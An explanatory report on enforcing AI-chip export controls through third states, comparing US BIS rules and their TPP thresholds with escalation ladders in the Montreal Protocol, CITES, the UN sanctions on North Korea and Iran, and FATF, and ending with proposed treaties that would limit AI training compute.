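# Enforcing export controls and sanctions on AI computing power through third states

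## AI chips, export controls and the place of third states

States use export controls and sanctions on AI computing power to try to keep other states from acquiring the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. The United States has the largest programme, which began in October 2022 and mainly targets China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the controls are meant to limit China's progress in weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, all of which advanced AI models could help advance. China has responded with its own export controls on raw materials that chipmakers need.

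AI chips that reach Chinese buyers usually pass through other countries first. Firms in Taiwan make most of the chips, and traders, server builders and data centres in many other countries buy them, assemble them into machines, sell them on or rent them out. A government that wants to deny the chips to a rival must therefore enforce much of its policy on other governments' territory.

### Why compute can be controlled

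AI systems require data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, but compute requires physical processors that must be housed, wired together, cooled and powered. A single AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Developers need thousands of them at once to train a leading model, and still more to serve it to the public. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes most AI compute to everyday use rather than training, although one training run takes far more compute than answering one user. A state short of chips is therefore at a disadvantage in both building and using AI.

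*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable because training uses a lot of power at a physical site. It is excludable because governments can withhold advanced chips through licensing. It is quantifiable because engineers can count a chip's operations per second as a rough proxy for what it can do.

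Both detectability and excludability have limits. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but Ansari concedes that it is not enough on its own to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Excludability is more fragile because it lasts only while a few firms in a few friendly countries make the best chips, and Ansari expects that period to be limited. The controls may even shorten it. Some critics argue that they push China to build its own chip industry faster, while others reply that Beijing had started doing so well before October 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* presents both views without choosing between them.

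### The path of a chip

Nvidia and AMD, the two American firms whose AI chips appear most often in the US rules, design their chips but own no chip factories. They send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists heavy reliance on TSMC among the main risks to Nvidia's shares. The foundry depends on lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced ones.

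The processor also needs very fast memory beside it, known as high-bandwidth memory, most of which South Korean firms make. A packaging firm, or the foundry itself, mounts the processor and memory on a common base and tests the result. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, which, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, was likely to burden America's foreign partners heavily. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries and packaging firms should check the orders they fill.

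From here on, the product looks like ordinary commercial freight. A server maker fits the chips, often eight to a machine, onto boards with general-purpose processors and networking gear. It may sell the servers directly to a large customer or to a distributor, who may sell to a reseller, who may sell them again. The servers end up in a data centre, whose owner may use the chips or rent them out by the hour. Customers who rent them can be in another country, an arrangement known as remote access.

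Third states are involved at both ends of this path. Before the chip is made, the important ones are Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where the sender has to deal with a few governments and a few very large firms. After packaging, any country with a port, a trading company and enough electricity can be involved. BIS has had to allow for this trade. When it widened its controls in October 2023, it also issued a temporary general licence, valid to the end of 2025, that let companies continue assembling, testing and distributing controlled products in newly covered countries, provided that neither the company nor the final user belonged to a country of concern. Mondaq (2023), a site that carries law firms' commentary, says the aim was to avoid disrupting supply chains.

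Public accounts are little help in tracing where chips go. Nvidia breaks down its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and the end customer and shipping address may be elsewhere, according to the filing reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. A sale that Nvidia books under Singapore, for example, does not show that the chips went there or stayed there.

### Export controls, sanctions and trade halts

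An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. A sanction is a restriction imposed on a state, firm or person because of their conduct, either to punish it or to make them change it. A trade halt is a complete stop to trade with a state, in one class of goods or in all of them.

Export controls, sanctions and trade bans overlap in practice. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and bodies to which exports need a licence that officials usually refuse. The list is legally an export control, but it affects a listed firm much as a sanction would. Licensing can also have nearly the same effect as a trade ban, depending on the standard officials apply. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. Under a presumption of denial,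 they refuse unless the applicant has an unusually good case, and if they refuse consistently, trade in that class of goods almost stops without a formal ban.

The state that imposes a measure is the sender, and the state it is aimed at is the target. Any other state through which the goods or services can pass is a third state. Since late 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to ship controlled AI chips to Saudi Arabia, Vietnam or Kazakhstan as well as to China, so the licence requirement alone does not distinguish third states from the target. The difference lies in how BIS treated applications. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), BIS presumed approval for the first three countries and denial for China and the other members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's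 *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) interprets the wider licence requirement as a move against China's use of transshipment points. On that reading, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam became subject to US licensing because chips shipped there might be sent on to China.

### How the rules measure a chip

To control AI chips without controlling every processor on the market, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance, or TPP:

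TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, the step neural networks repeat most. Engineers conventionally count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation.

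Nvidia rates the standard server version of the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same and a designer gains nothing by quoting speeds at a different precision. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data in which the chip can skip many of the zeros, but BIS counts the ordinary rate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which gives a similar figure of 16,000 each.

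The main thresholds date from October 2023. A chip falls into the stricter class if it has

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of at least 5.92.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in the first test, and its performance density is around 19, based on a silicon area of about 814 square millimetres.

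The second test, on performance density, closes a gap in the first. Without it, a buyer who cannot get one chip with a TPP of 4,800 could order three with 1,600 each and connect them. Under the density test, a chip with a TPP of 1,600 escapes the stricter class only if its silicon covers more than about 270 square millimetres (1,600 divided by 5.92). That much silicon is expensive for such modest performance, which makes the workaround a poor deal. The 2022 rule used a different second criterion, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower links.

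According to Mondaq, a second, less strict class covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. As the rule stood in 2023, an exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale of these chips to China and learn within 25 days whether it could go ahead or needed a licence. The thresholds don't apply to chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. This exempts most gaming hardware, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that consumer chips keep getting stronger and could eventually be used for the purposes the controls are meant to prevent.

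### The American controls since 2022

BIS issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022, covering sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI and of the equipment for making them. On 17 October 2023 it added the density test, raised the number of countries under licensing to about 40, and extended the requirement to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever it operates. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted more than 100 countries into tiers. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fall below the thresholds. In May it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which was about to take effect. BIS loosened its policy in January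 2026, allowing sales of the much stronger H200 to be approved case by case. The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026 according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), extends licensing to chips for data centres abroad that sell large amounts of computing time to Chinese companies.

The Diffusion Rule never bound anyone in practice, but the dispute over it shows how third states see such measures. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports that the European Commission objected that the tiers would have downgraded dozens of countries to second-class status. The Commission described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. American chipmakers added that countries under a quota might turn to Chinese suppliers. The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until the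 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it.

The H200 rule of January 2026 changed the standard for reviewing licence applications but left the thresholds alone. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with larger and faster memory, so it still needs a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials no longer presume denial for users in China and Macau if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year.

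In return, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users. It must also certify that the total computing performance exported to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product since its launch. If US customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could have 500,000. Military and intelligence users may not have the chips on their premises or access them remotely. The exporter must describe how the Chinese recipient screens its own customers and secures its building, and must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A recipient that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass on models trained on them to users not named in the application.

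An independent US-headquartered laboratory must also test samples from every shipment on American soil before export. Only exports from the United States qualify. Applications to re-export H200s from Singapore to China still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to supply them to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A Shenzhen firm therefore has a better chance of a licence for chips it will use in China than for chips in its own data centre in Kuala Lumpur. The rule makes more sense as a way to move the trade onto a route that starts under American jurisdiction, where officials can count and test the chips at least once, than as a way to control where the chips end up. American inspectors have less access to chips in China than anywhere else.

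### What a sender cannot do abroad

Within its borders, the United States can search a warehouse, seize a shipment, demand a company's records and arrest its managers, but it can do none of this on its own authority in a third state. Even if it claims control under American law over a chip that a Taiwanese foundry made and a Malaysian company bought, its officials gain no right to enter the building where the chip is supposed to be.

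Controls on AI chips work only if someone can confirm who is using a chip after its sale, detect when a shipment is diverted in another country, and stop a barred customer from renting chips it is not allowed to buy. Ansari finds that the controls currently provide none of these abilities. BIS can threaten an exporter that wants further licences and cut off a foreign buyer that wants further deliveries. But to check whether the servers listed in shipping papers are in a data centre in Johor, its officers need the operator to let them in and, as a rule, the Malaysian government to allow the visit.

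## Escalation ladders in existing treaties and sanctions regimes

When a sender's officials have no powers in a third state, the sender needs that state to act for it, and a treaty is one way to arrange this. The members agree beforehand what counts as a violation and what each must do in response. The responses often form an escalation ladder, an ordered series from mild to severe with rules for moving up and down. None of the regimes below was designed for computing power, but all of them restrict trade or finance and rely on countries that have no dispute of their own with the violator.

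Escalation ladders in existing treaties and sanctions regimes differ most in how many governments must agree before a measure takes effect. The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries that have not joined it applies without a vote, while any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a sanction.

### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans and the halons in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries accepted early deadlines, while developing countries got later ones and a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the change. A country that stayed out could in principle have kept making the chemicals and taken over the market the members were leaving.

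The drafters responded with a trade ban. Under *Article 4* of the treaty, as published by its secretariat at the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), every party had to stop importing the first group of CFCs and halons from non-parties (states that have not joined) on 1 January 1990, and to stop exporting to them on 1 January 1993. Later amendments extended the ban to more chemicals, and the parties also agreed to bar products that contained some of them. Parties must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce them. The article also provides for a ban on goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. According to *Russia's Non-Compliance Tests the Ozone Regime* (Werksman, 1996), the parties decided in 1993 that this ban was not feasible, though they kept the option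 in the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties applies without anyone having to accuse a state of wrongdoing. Every party must cut off trade in the controlled substances with a state that has not joined, and the ban ends when that state joins. The parties need to make a decision only to exempt a non-party, which can keep trading if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the control measures and it has submitted data to prove it. Non-party status is defined separately for each substance, so a state that joined the original treaty but not a later amendment is a non-party for the substances that amendment covers. Russia broke this rule in 2009 by exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs, a less ozone-depleting substitute for CFCs, to a country that had not joined the relevant amendments. UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* records that the parties found a breach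 but took no further action because Russia had since tightened its regulations.

The ban seems to have worked mainly as a threat. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, attributed the high membership among developing countries mostly to the trade sanctions against outsiders and to the Multilateral Fund. Because countries faced the threat and the offer of money together, it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. Victor also cautioned that nobody yet knew whether the parties would carry out the sanctions.

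### What the ozone treaty does about its own members

Members that miss their targets face a much gentler process. UNEP's *Annex II* (1998) lists three ways to start it. Another party can submit a complaint with supporting information, the secretariat can raise a problem it notices in its reporting work, or a party can report itself. After a complaint, the accused party normally has three months to reply, and the secretariat must send the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of receiving the complaint. The committee has ten parties, elected for two-year terms with a fair geographical spread. It seeks an "amicable solution" and can gather information in a party's territory only if that party invites it. A party involved in a case cannot help draft or adopt the committee's recommendation, even if it sits on the committee. The full Meeting of the Parties then decides the case.

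UNEP's *Annex V* gives the meeting an indicative list of measures under three letters:

- A: assistance, including money, technology and training
- B: cautions
- C: suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, including trade rights

Norway and some other parties had wanted a tougher system. Victor explains that they did not get it because many countries had joined to escape the trade ban without knowing how they would meet their obligations, and the treaty did not let them opt out of individual provisions. These countries had good reason to keep the penalties for members weak. The trade ban on non-members therefore made it harder to agree on tough penalties for members, and Victor suggests that future negotiators should settle the compliance procedure together with the main commitments.

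Victor judged in 1996 that the indicative list had not changed any party's behaviour and would not do so in future. Threats to withhold money worked better. Mauritania had failed to report its data despite repeated requests, so the committee recommended that it lose its developing-country status, which gave it access to the Multilateral Fund. Mauritania then sent the data, and the parties dropped the draft decision at their Vienna meeting in December 1995, according to UNEP's *Report of the 7th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). The same meeting also had to deal with Russia, where compliance meant closing factories, which is harder than reporting data.

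### Russia's missed deadline

Russia warned the other parties in October 1994 that it would probably miss the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending CFC use. It had met its earlier targets, but Werksman attributes this to the collapse of Soviet industry, which had cut production without any change in how factories worked. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new trade restrictions. It had meant to take the request straight to the full meeting of the parties, but the Implementation Committee treated it as a self-reported case of non-compliance.

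The committee offered a package of aid and trade limits. Russia accepted most of it but objected to the paragraphs on monitoring and trade. In Vienna its delegate argued that the measures on the indicative list had to be applied in order, starting with assistance, then a caution, and only then a sanction. He complained that the parties had gone straight to sanctions against a country that had complied for five years, and he asked for a vote. The secretariat answered that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the objection in the report. The chair did so. The parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, on a technical question. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and thinks it may matter more for the treaty's future than the decision itself, because it prevents a violator from vetoing decisions in its own case.

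UNEP's *Decision VII/18* allowed Russia to export the chemicals to the industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the group of former Soviet republics that included Belarus and Ukraine. Russia had to make sure these buyers did not re-export them. Developing countries had pushed for this condition, and Werksman points out that some of them competed with Russia for the remaining legal market. The text permits some exports without expressly forbidding others, so Werksman doubts whether it imposed a ban. Russia nonetheless moved to restrict its exports to developing countries and to stop re-export through licensing.

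The re-export condition made Russia answerable for what traders did in other countries, where its officials had no authority. Russia replied that controlling this trade also required the importing country's cooperation. The treaty's technical experts warned that a complete ban on Russian exports to neighbouring countries could feed a black market or lead other countries, such as Tajikistan, to restart idle plants. Smuggling was already serious. Werksman cites a Worldwatch Institute estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled what the EU could legally produce that year.

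The parties had more leverage over Russia through aid than through trade restrictions. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so its aid came through the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The facility released the money in stages and made the second stage depend on satisfactory answers to the Implementation Committee's questions. Werksman expected these specific payments to influence Russia more than the loosely worded trade restrictions.

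By 1998 the parties were using the first two items on the list together and threatening the third. According to UNEP's *Decision X/26*, Russia had cut its use of CFCs from 20,990 tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, weighted by ozone damage, but was still far out of compliance. The parties continued its aid and treated it as a member in good standing as long as it kept to its plan. They also formally cautioned it that if it fell behind, they would consider measures under item C, which could include cutting off its supply of CFCs under Article 4. According to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*, ten donor countries had promised US$19 million that October to compensate Russian producers for closing their plants, on top of US$10 million from the Global Environment Facility.

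Russia also missed its interim targets for 1999 and 2000, but it stopped importing and exporting the main chemicals in March 2000 and closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000, as UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* notes. Its data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out, and the parties commended it in 2002 in UNEP's *Decision XIV/35*. The plants closed less than two weeks before the end of the five-year extension that Russia had requested and the parties had refused. In practice Russia got the time anyway, under supervision and with the other parties' money. But the refusal kept the deadline intact for everyone else and gave the parties grounds for attaching conditions to the aid.

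### CITES and the three weeks' pressure on Mexico

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, uses trade measures much faster and more broadly. It had 184 members and covered more than 40,900 species in 2023, according to Courthouse News. Exporters of a listed plant or animal need permits from their own government. A recommendation to suspend trade asks all the other members to stop accepting commercial shipments from the country concerned. The recommendation does not bind them the way a Security Council sanction does, but exporters gain nothing from a shipment that customs officers abroad refuse.

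Mexico's case concerned the totoaba, a large fish in the Gulf of California whose swim bladder sells for high prices in Asia for use in traditional medicine. Reuters explained that nets set for totoaba also drown the vaquita, the world's smallest porpoise, and had brought it close to extinction. In summer 2021, Mexico relaxed enforcement of a fishing ban in the vaquita's habitat. In November 2022, the Standing Committee, a smaller group of members that handles compliance between the full conferences, gave Mexico until 28 February 2023 to produce an adequate plan against illegal fishing and trade.

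Mexico submitted a plan on 27 February. The secretariat judged it inadequate and on 27 March recommended that members suspend all commercial trade with Mexico in listed species. It did not need a new vote from the members because the Standing Committee had already set the demand and the deadline. The secretariat told members that the suspension would last until it had assessed a revised plan as adequate (CITES's notification of the suspension, 2023). Mexico sent a revised plan on 7 April after high-level talks, and the secretariat lifted the suspension that month "with immediate effect" (CITES's notification of the withdrawal, 2023).

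The halt was quick partly because it was so broad, covering far more than the totoaba. The Center for Biological Diversity, an American conservation group, counted nearly 3,150 listed Mexican species, and EcoAméricas' *Cites raps Mexico over vaquitas, calls for trade ban* named mahogany, orchids, tarantulas and reptile leather among the goods at risk. Legal exporters with no connection to the fishery therefore had a reason to press their government. A penalty confined to the totoaba trade would not have affected them, or the smugglers, who did not use permits anyway.

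Mexico, however, got the suspension lifted by submitting a plan, not by reducing the number of nets in the water. The secretariat checked whether the plan contained the required elements, which it could do from Geneva in days. Checking whether Mexico carried out the plan took longer. The Standing Committee still had the totoaba on its agenda in November 2023, when it received CITES's *Totoabas (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023), a report from the secretariat. Outsiders could not check everything, because the version of the plan that members received that July, CITES's *Compliance action plan on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023), was redacted. Mexico was also under pressure from the United States, which was pursuing the vaquita's protection through its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-54* describes.

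### From nuclear inspectors to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to verify that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Separate bodies find and punish violations. Inspectors report to the IAEA's Director General, who takes the matter to its Board of Governors. The board has 35 member states and decides most questions by simple majority, with no vetoes. Under Article XII of the IAEA's statute, the board calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance and recommend that the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote, but neither the board nor the conference can impose a trade embargo.

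Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order economic sanctions that every UN member must carry out, including countries that had no say in the decision. This is the strongest duty on third states in any of the regimes described here. But a resolution needs nine of the council's 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have very different interests, can each veto it.

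An IAEA finding can therefore have no consequences for years. The board first found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993. The council asked the country to reconsider its planned withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States then negotiated a freeze of North Korea's reactors. After that deal broke down, North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, and the board reported the country to the council a second time. The council imposed binding sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the first finding.

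From then on the council climbed steadily, as its main resolutions show.

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Ban on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second test | Wider arms embargo; cargo inspections; a Panel of Experts |
| 2094 (March 2013) | Third test | Limits on financial services and bulk cash |
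| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo to and from the country; limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth test | Annual cap on coal exports of about $400 million |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Two long-range missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth test | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil imports of 2 million barrels a year |
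| 2397 (December 2017) | Another long-range missile test | Oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels; workers abroad to return within two years |

The UN Security Council passed all eight sanctions resolutions on North Korea unanimously. After a nuclear test, it took between five days (in 2006) and almost twelve weeks (in late 2016) to agree on a response. The early measures targeted weapons and luxury goods. The council did not target the coal trade, one of North Korea's largest sources of foreign currency, until 2016, when the country had already tested four nuclear devices. Escalating slowly kept the support of China and Russia, but it also gave North Korea ten years to adapt to each step and to finish much of the work that the sanctions were supposed to prevent.

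In Resolution 2397, the council also promised to restrict North Korea's oil supply further if it tested another nuclear device or intercontinental missile. Any new restriction still needed a vote, although the promise looked automatic. After North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests in 2022, the United States drafted a resolution to lower the oil caps. Thirteen members voted for it that May, but Russia and China vetoed it. China argued that further sanctions would not solve the problem and that Washington should offer talks and some relief instead.

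Russia went further in March 2024 and vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts, which had investigated sanctions evasion for the council since 2009. China abstained, and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia said the panel had become a tool of Western governments and the sanctions needed regular review and an end date. The United States and its allies replied that Russia wanted to hide its own purchases of North Korean weapons, which the panel had begun to investigate. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024.

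The sanctions outlasted the panel. They have no expiry date, so removing them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Because any permanent member can block the council from tightening or lifting the measures, every state is still legally bound by rules that the council no longer has experts to monitor. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over some of the panel's work. The team's first report, published in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. No permanent member can veto the team's findings, but the team has no UN mandate, and governments that distrust its members can dismiss its reports as partisan.

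### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to solve the veto problem in advance. The IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions, but reported it to the UN Security Council only in February 2006. The first sanctions followed that December. By 2010 the council had banned trade in nuclear and missile goods and most sales of heavy weapons, and had frozen the assets of many Iranian firms and officials. The 2015 deal suspended these sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Russia and China would probably have vetoed any ordinary resolution to restore them later.

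Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore made the council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of on restoring sanctions. Any participant in the deal could notify the council of what it believed was significant non-performance by another. The council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the continuation, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by voting no.

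The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback procedure in 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. The attempt failed because most of the UN Security Council held that the United States was no longer a participant. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. They pointed to Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. The IAEA's board had also found Iran in non-compliance again that June. On 19 September, four council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, too few to pass the resolution. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by six months also got four votes a week later, and the sanctions came back into force on the night of 27 September. The procedure took 30 days, compared with 15 months from the first finding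 of non-compliance in 2005 to the first sanctions in 2006.

Russia and China refused to recognise the result. They argued that the three European states had lost the right to use the mechanism by failing to keep their own commitments, and had skipped the deal's steps for settling disputes. In October 2025 they joined Iran in declaring that Resolution 2231 had expired as scheduled and that the council's role in the matter was over. The European states maintained that they had followed the procedure and that the restored measures bound all UN members. The EU and the United Kingdom reimposed their own sanctions. Although no veto could block snapback, the mechanism could not make Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, carry out the restored measures. A third state deciding whether to inspect an Iranian cargo now faced opposing legal opinions from permanent members of the council.

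### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) gets results without a treaty or any power to order sanctions. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later added the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation. It has about 40 members, but with regional partner bodies it assesses some 200 countries and territories against a common set of recommendations. Assessors examine a country's laws and how well they work. A poor enough result starts a further review, and the country usually gets a year to fix the worst problems before FATF decides whether to list it. Members make these decisions by consensus at meetings held three times a year.

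The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) keeps two lists of countries. Those on the grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. FATF asks other countries to take the listing into account but does not tell them to apply stricter checks. For countries on the black list, it tells other governments to make their banks examine business with them more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as restricting financial dealings. North Korea and Iran have faced such countermeasures. When FATF added Myanmar to the black list in October 2022, it called only for closer checks. A country leaves the grey list once it has completed its plan and an inspection team has confirmed on site that the reforms are in place. Pakistan was on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 action items.

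Most of the enforcement comes from banks. They do not want to explain to their own regulators why they handled a suspicious payment from a listed country, so they charge more, ask more questions or drop customers there. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated the effect on 89 developing and emerging economies between 2000 and 2017, using a machine-learning technique to separate the effect of listing from other influences. Capital inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average when a country was grey-listed, which is a very large effect for a list that formally requires almost nothing of anyone. However, listed countries already have weak institutions, and the model may not fully separate the effect of listing from investors' existing concerns about them.

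In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki counted payments using records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers. They found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. This makes a real effect more plausible, but the number of payments is a narrower measure and a poor guide to their value, so the two estimates cannot be compared directly.

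The need for consensus also limits FATF. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, but through 2024 it did not agree to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. Its method has worked best on countries that depend on foreign banks and have no powerful allies among its members.

### Credibility, veto and speed

The quickest responses came where governments had made the difficult decision before they knew exactly when they would need it. The CITES secretariat could act against Mexico on a deadline that members had already set, three European states could restore the sanctions on Iran without winning a vote, and the ozone treaty's trade ban applied to countries outside the treaty from a fixed date. Where members had only promised to decide later, as with North Korea's oil, disagreement prevented a decision. Acting quickly did not guarantee that the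 target would change its conduct or that other states would cooperate, and in Russia's ozone case a slow process backed by funding eventually closed the plants.

| Regime | Credibility | Veto | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, non-parties | A ban that every member must apply, backed by aid for joining, draws states in | None over the ban; members decide only on exemptions | Automatic from fixed dates |
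| Montreal Protocol, members | Aid in stages moves a violator more than vague trade limits | A lone objector cannot block a decision | Six years from Russia's warning to the closure of its CFC plants |
| CITES | A halt that hits legal exporters gets a government's attention, though a plan may be enough to end it | None for Mexico once the committee had set its terms | Revised plan 11 days after the suspension |
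| Security Council, North Korea | A promised next step means little if it needs a new vote | Any permanent member can block both tighter sanctions and relief | Over 13 years from the first finding to sanctions |
| Security Council, Iran | Sanctions can return in law while major partners refuse to apply them | Reversed, so that a veto restores sanctions | 30 days |
| FATF | Banks enforce a list because they fear for their own business | Consensus protects countries with strong backers | Usually a year's warning before listing |

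## Escalation ladders proposed for agreements on AI compute

As of late 2026, no AI treaty provides for binding sanctions. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its members report to one another on how they apply it and settle disputes by negotiation. A state that breaks it does not risk losing chip supplies or trade.

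Researchers and campaigners have drafted much stricter agreements. The two most detailed come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They expect artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks) to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and its drafters admit they are not well versed in international law. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a very similar text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives control to the United States and China. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign it.

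Both drafts reach far into third states on the premise that one violation anywhere would endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but enforced nothing elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Chips for members only

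The MIRI drafts would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a computation. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need supervision. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Inspectors cannot check the size of a training run without knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, members must therefore bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities that their governments have declared and inspectors can monitor. Ownership of the chips does not change. Governments file a register of the chips' locations, types and numbers, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. They also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

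Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. At half their peak 8-bit speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would reach the supervised range in about a week but would need two years for a banned run.

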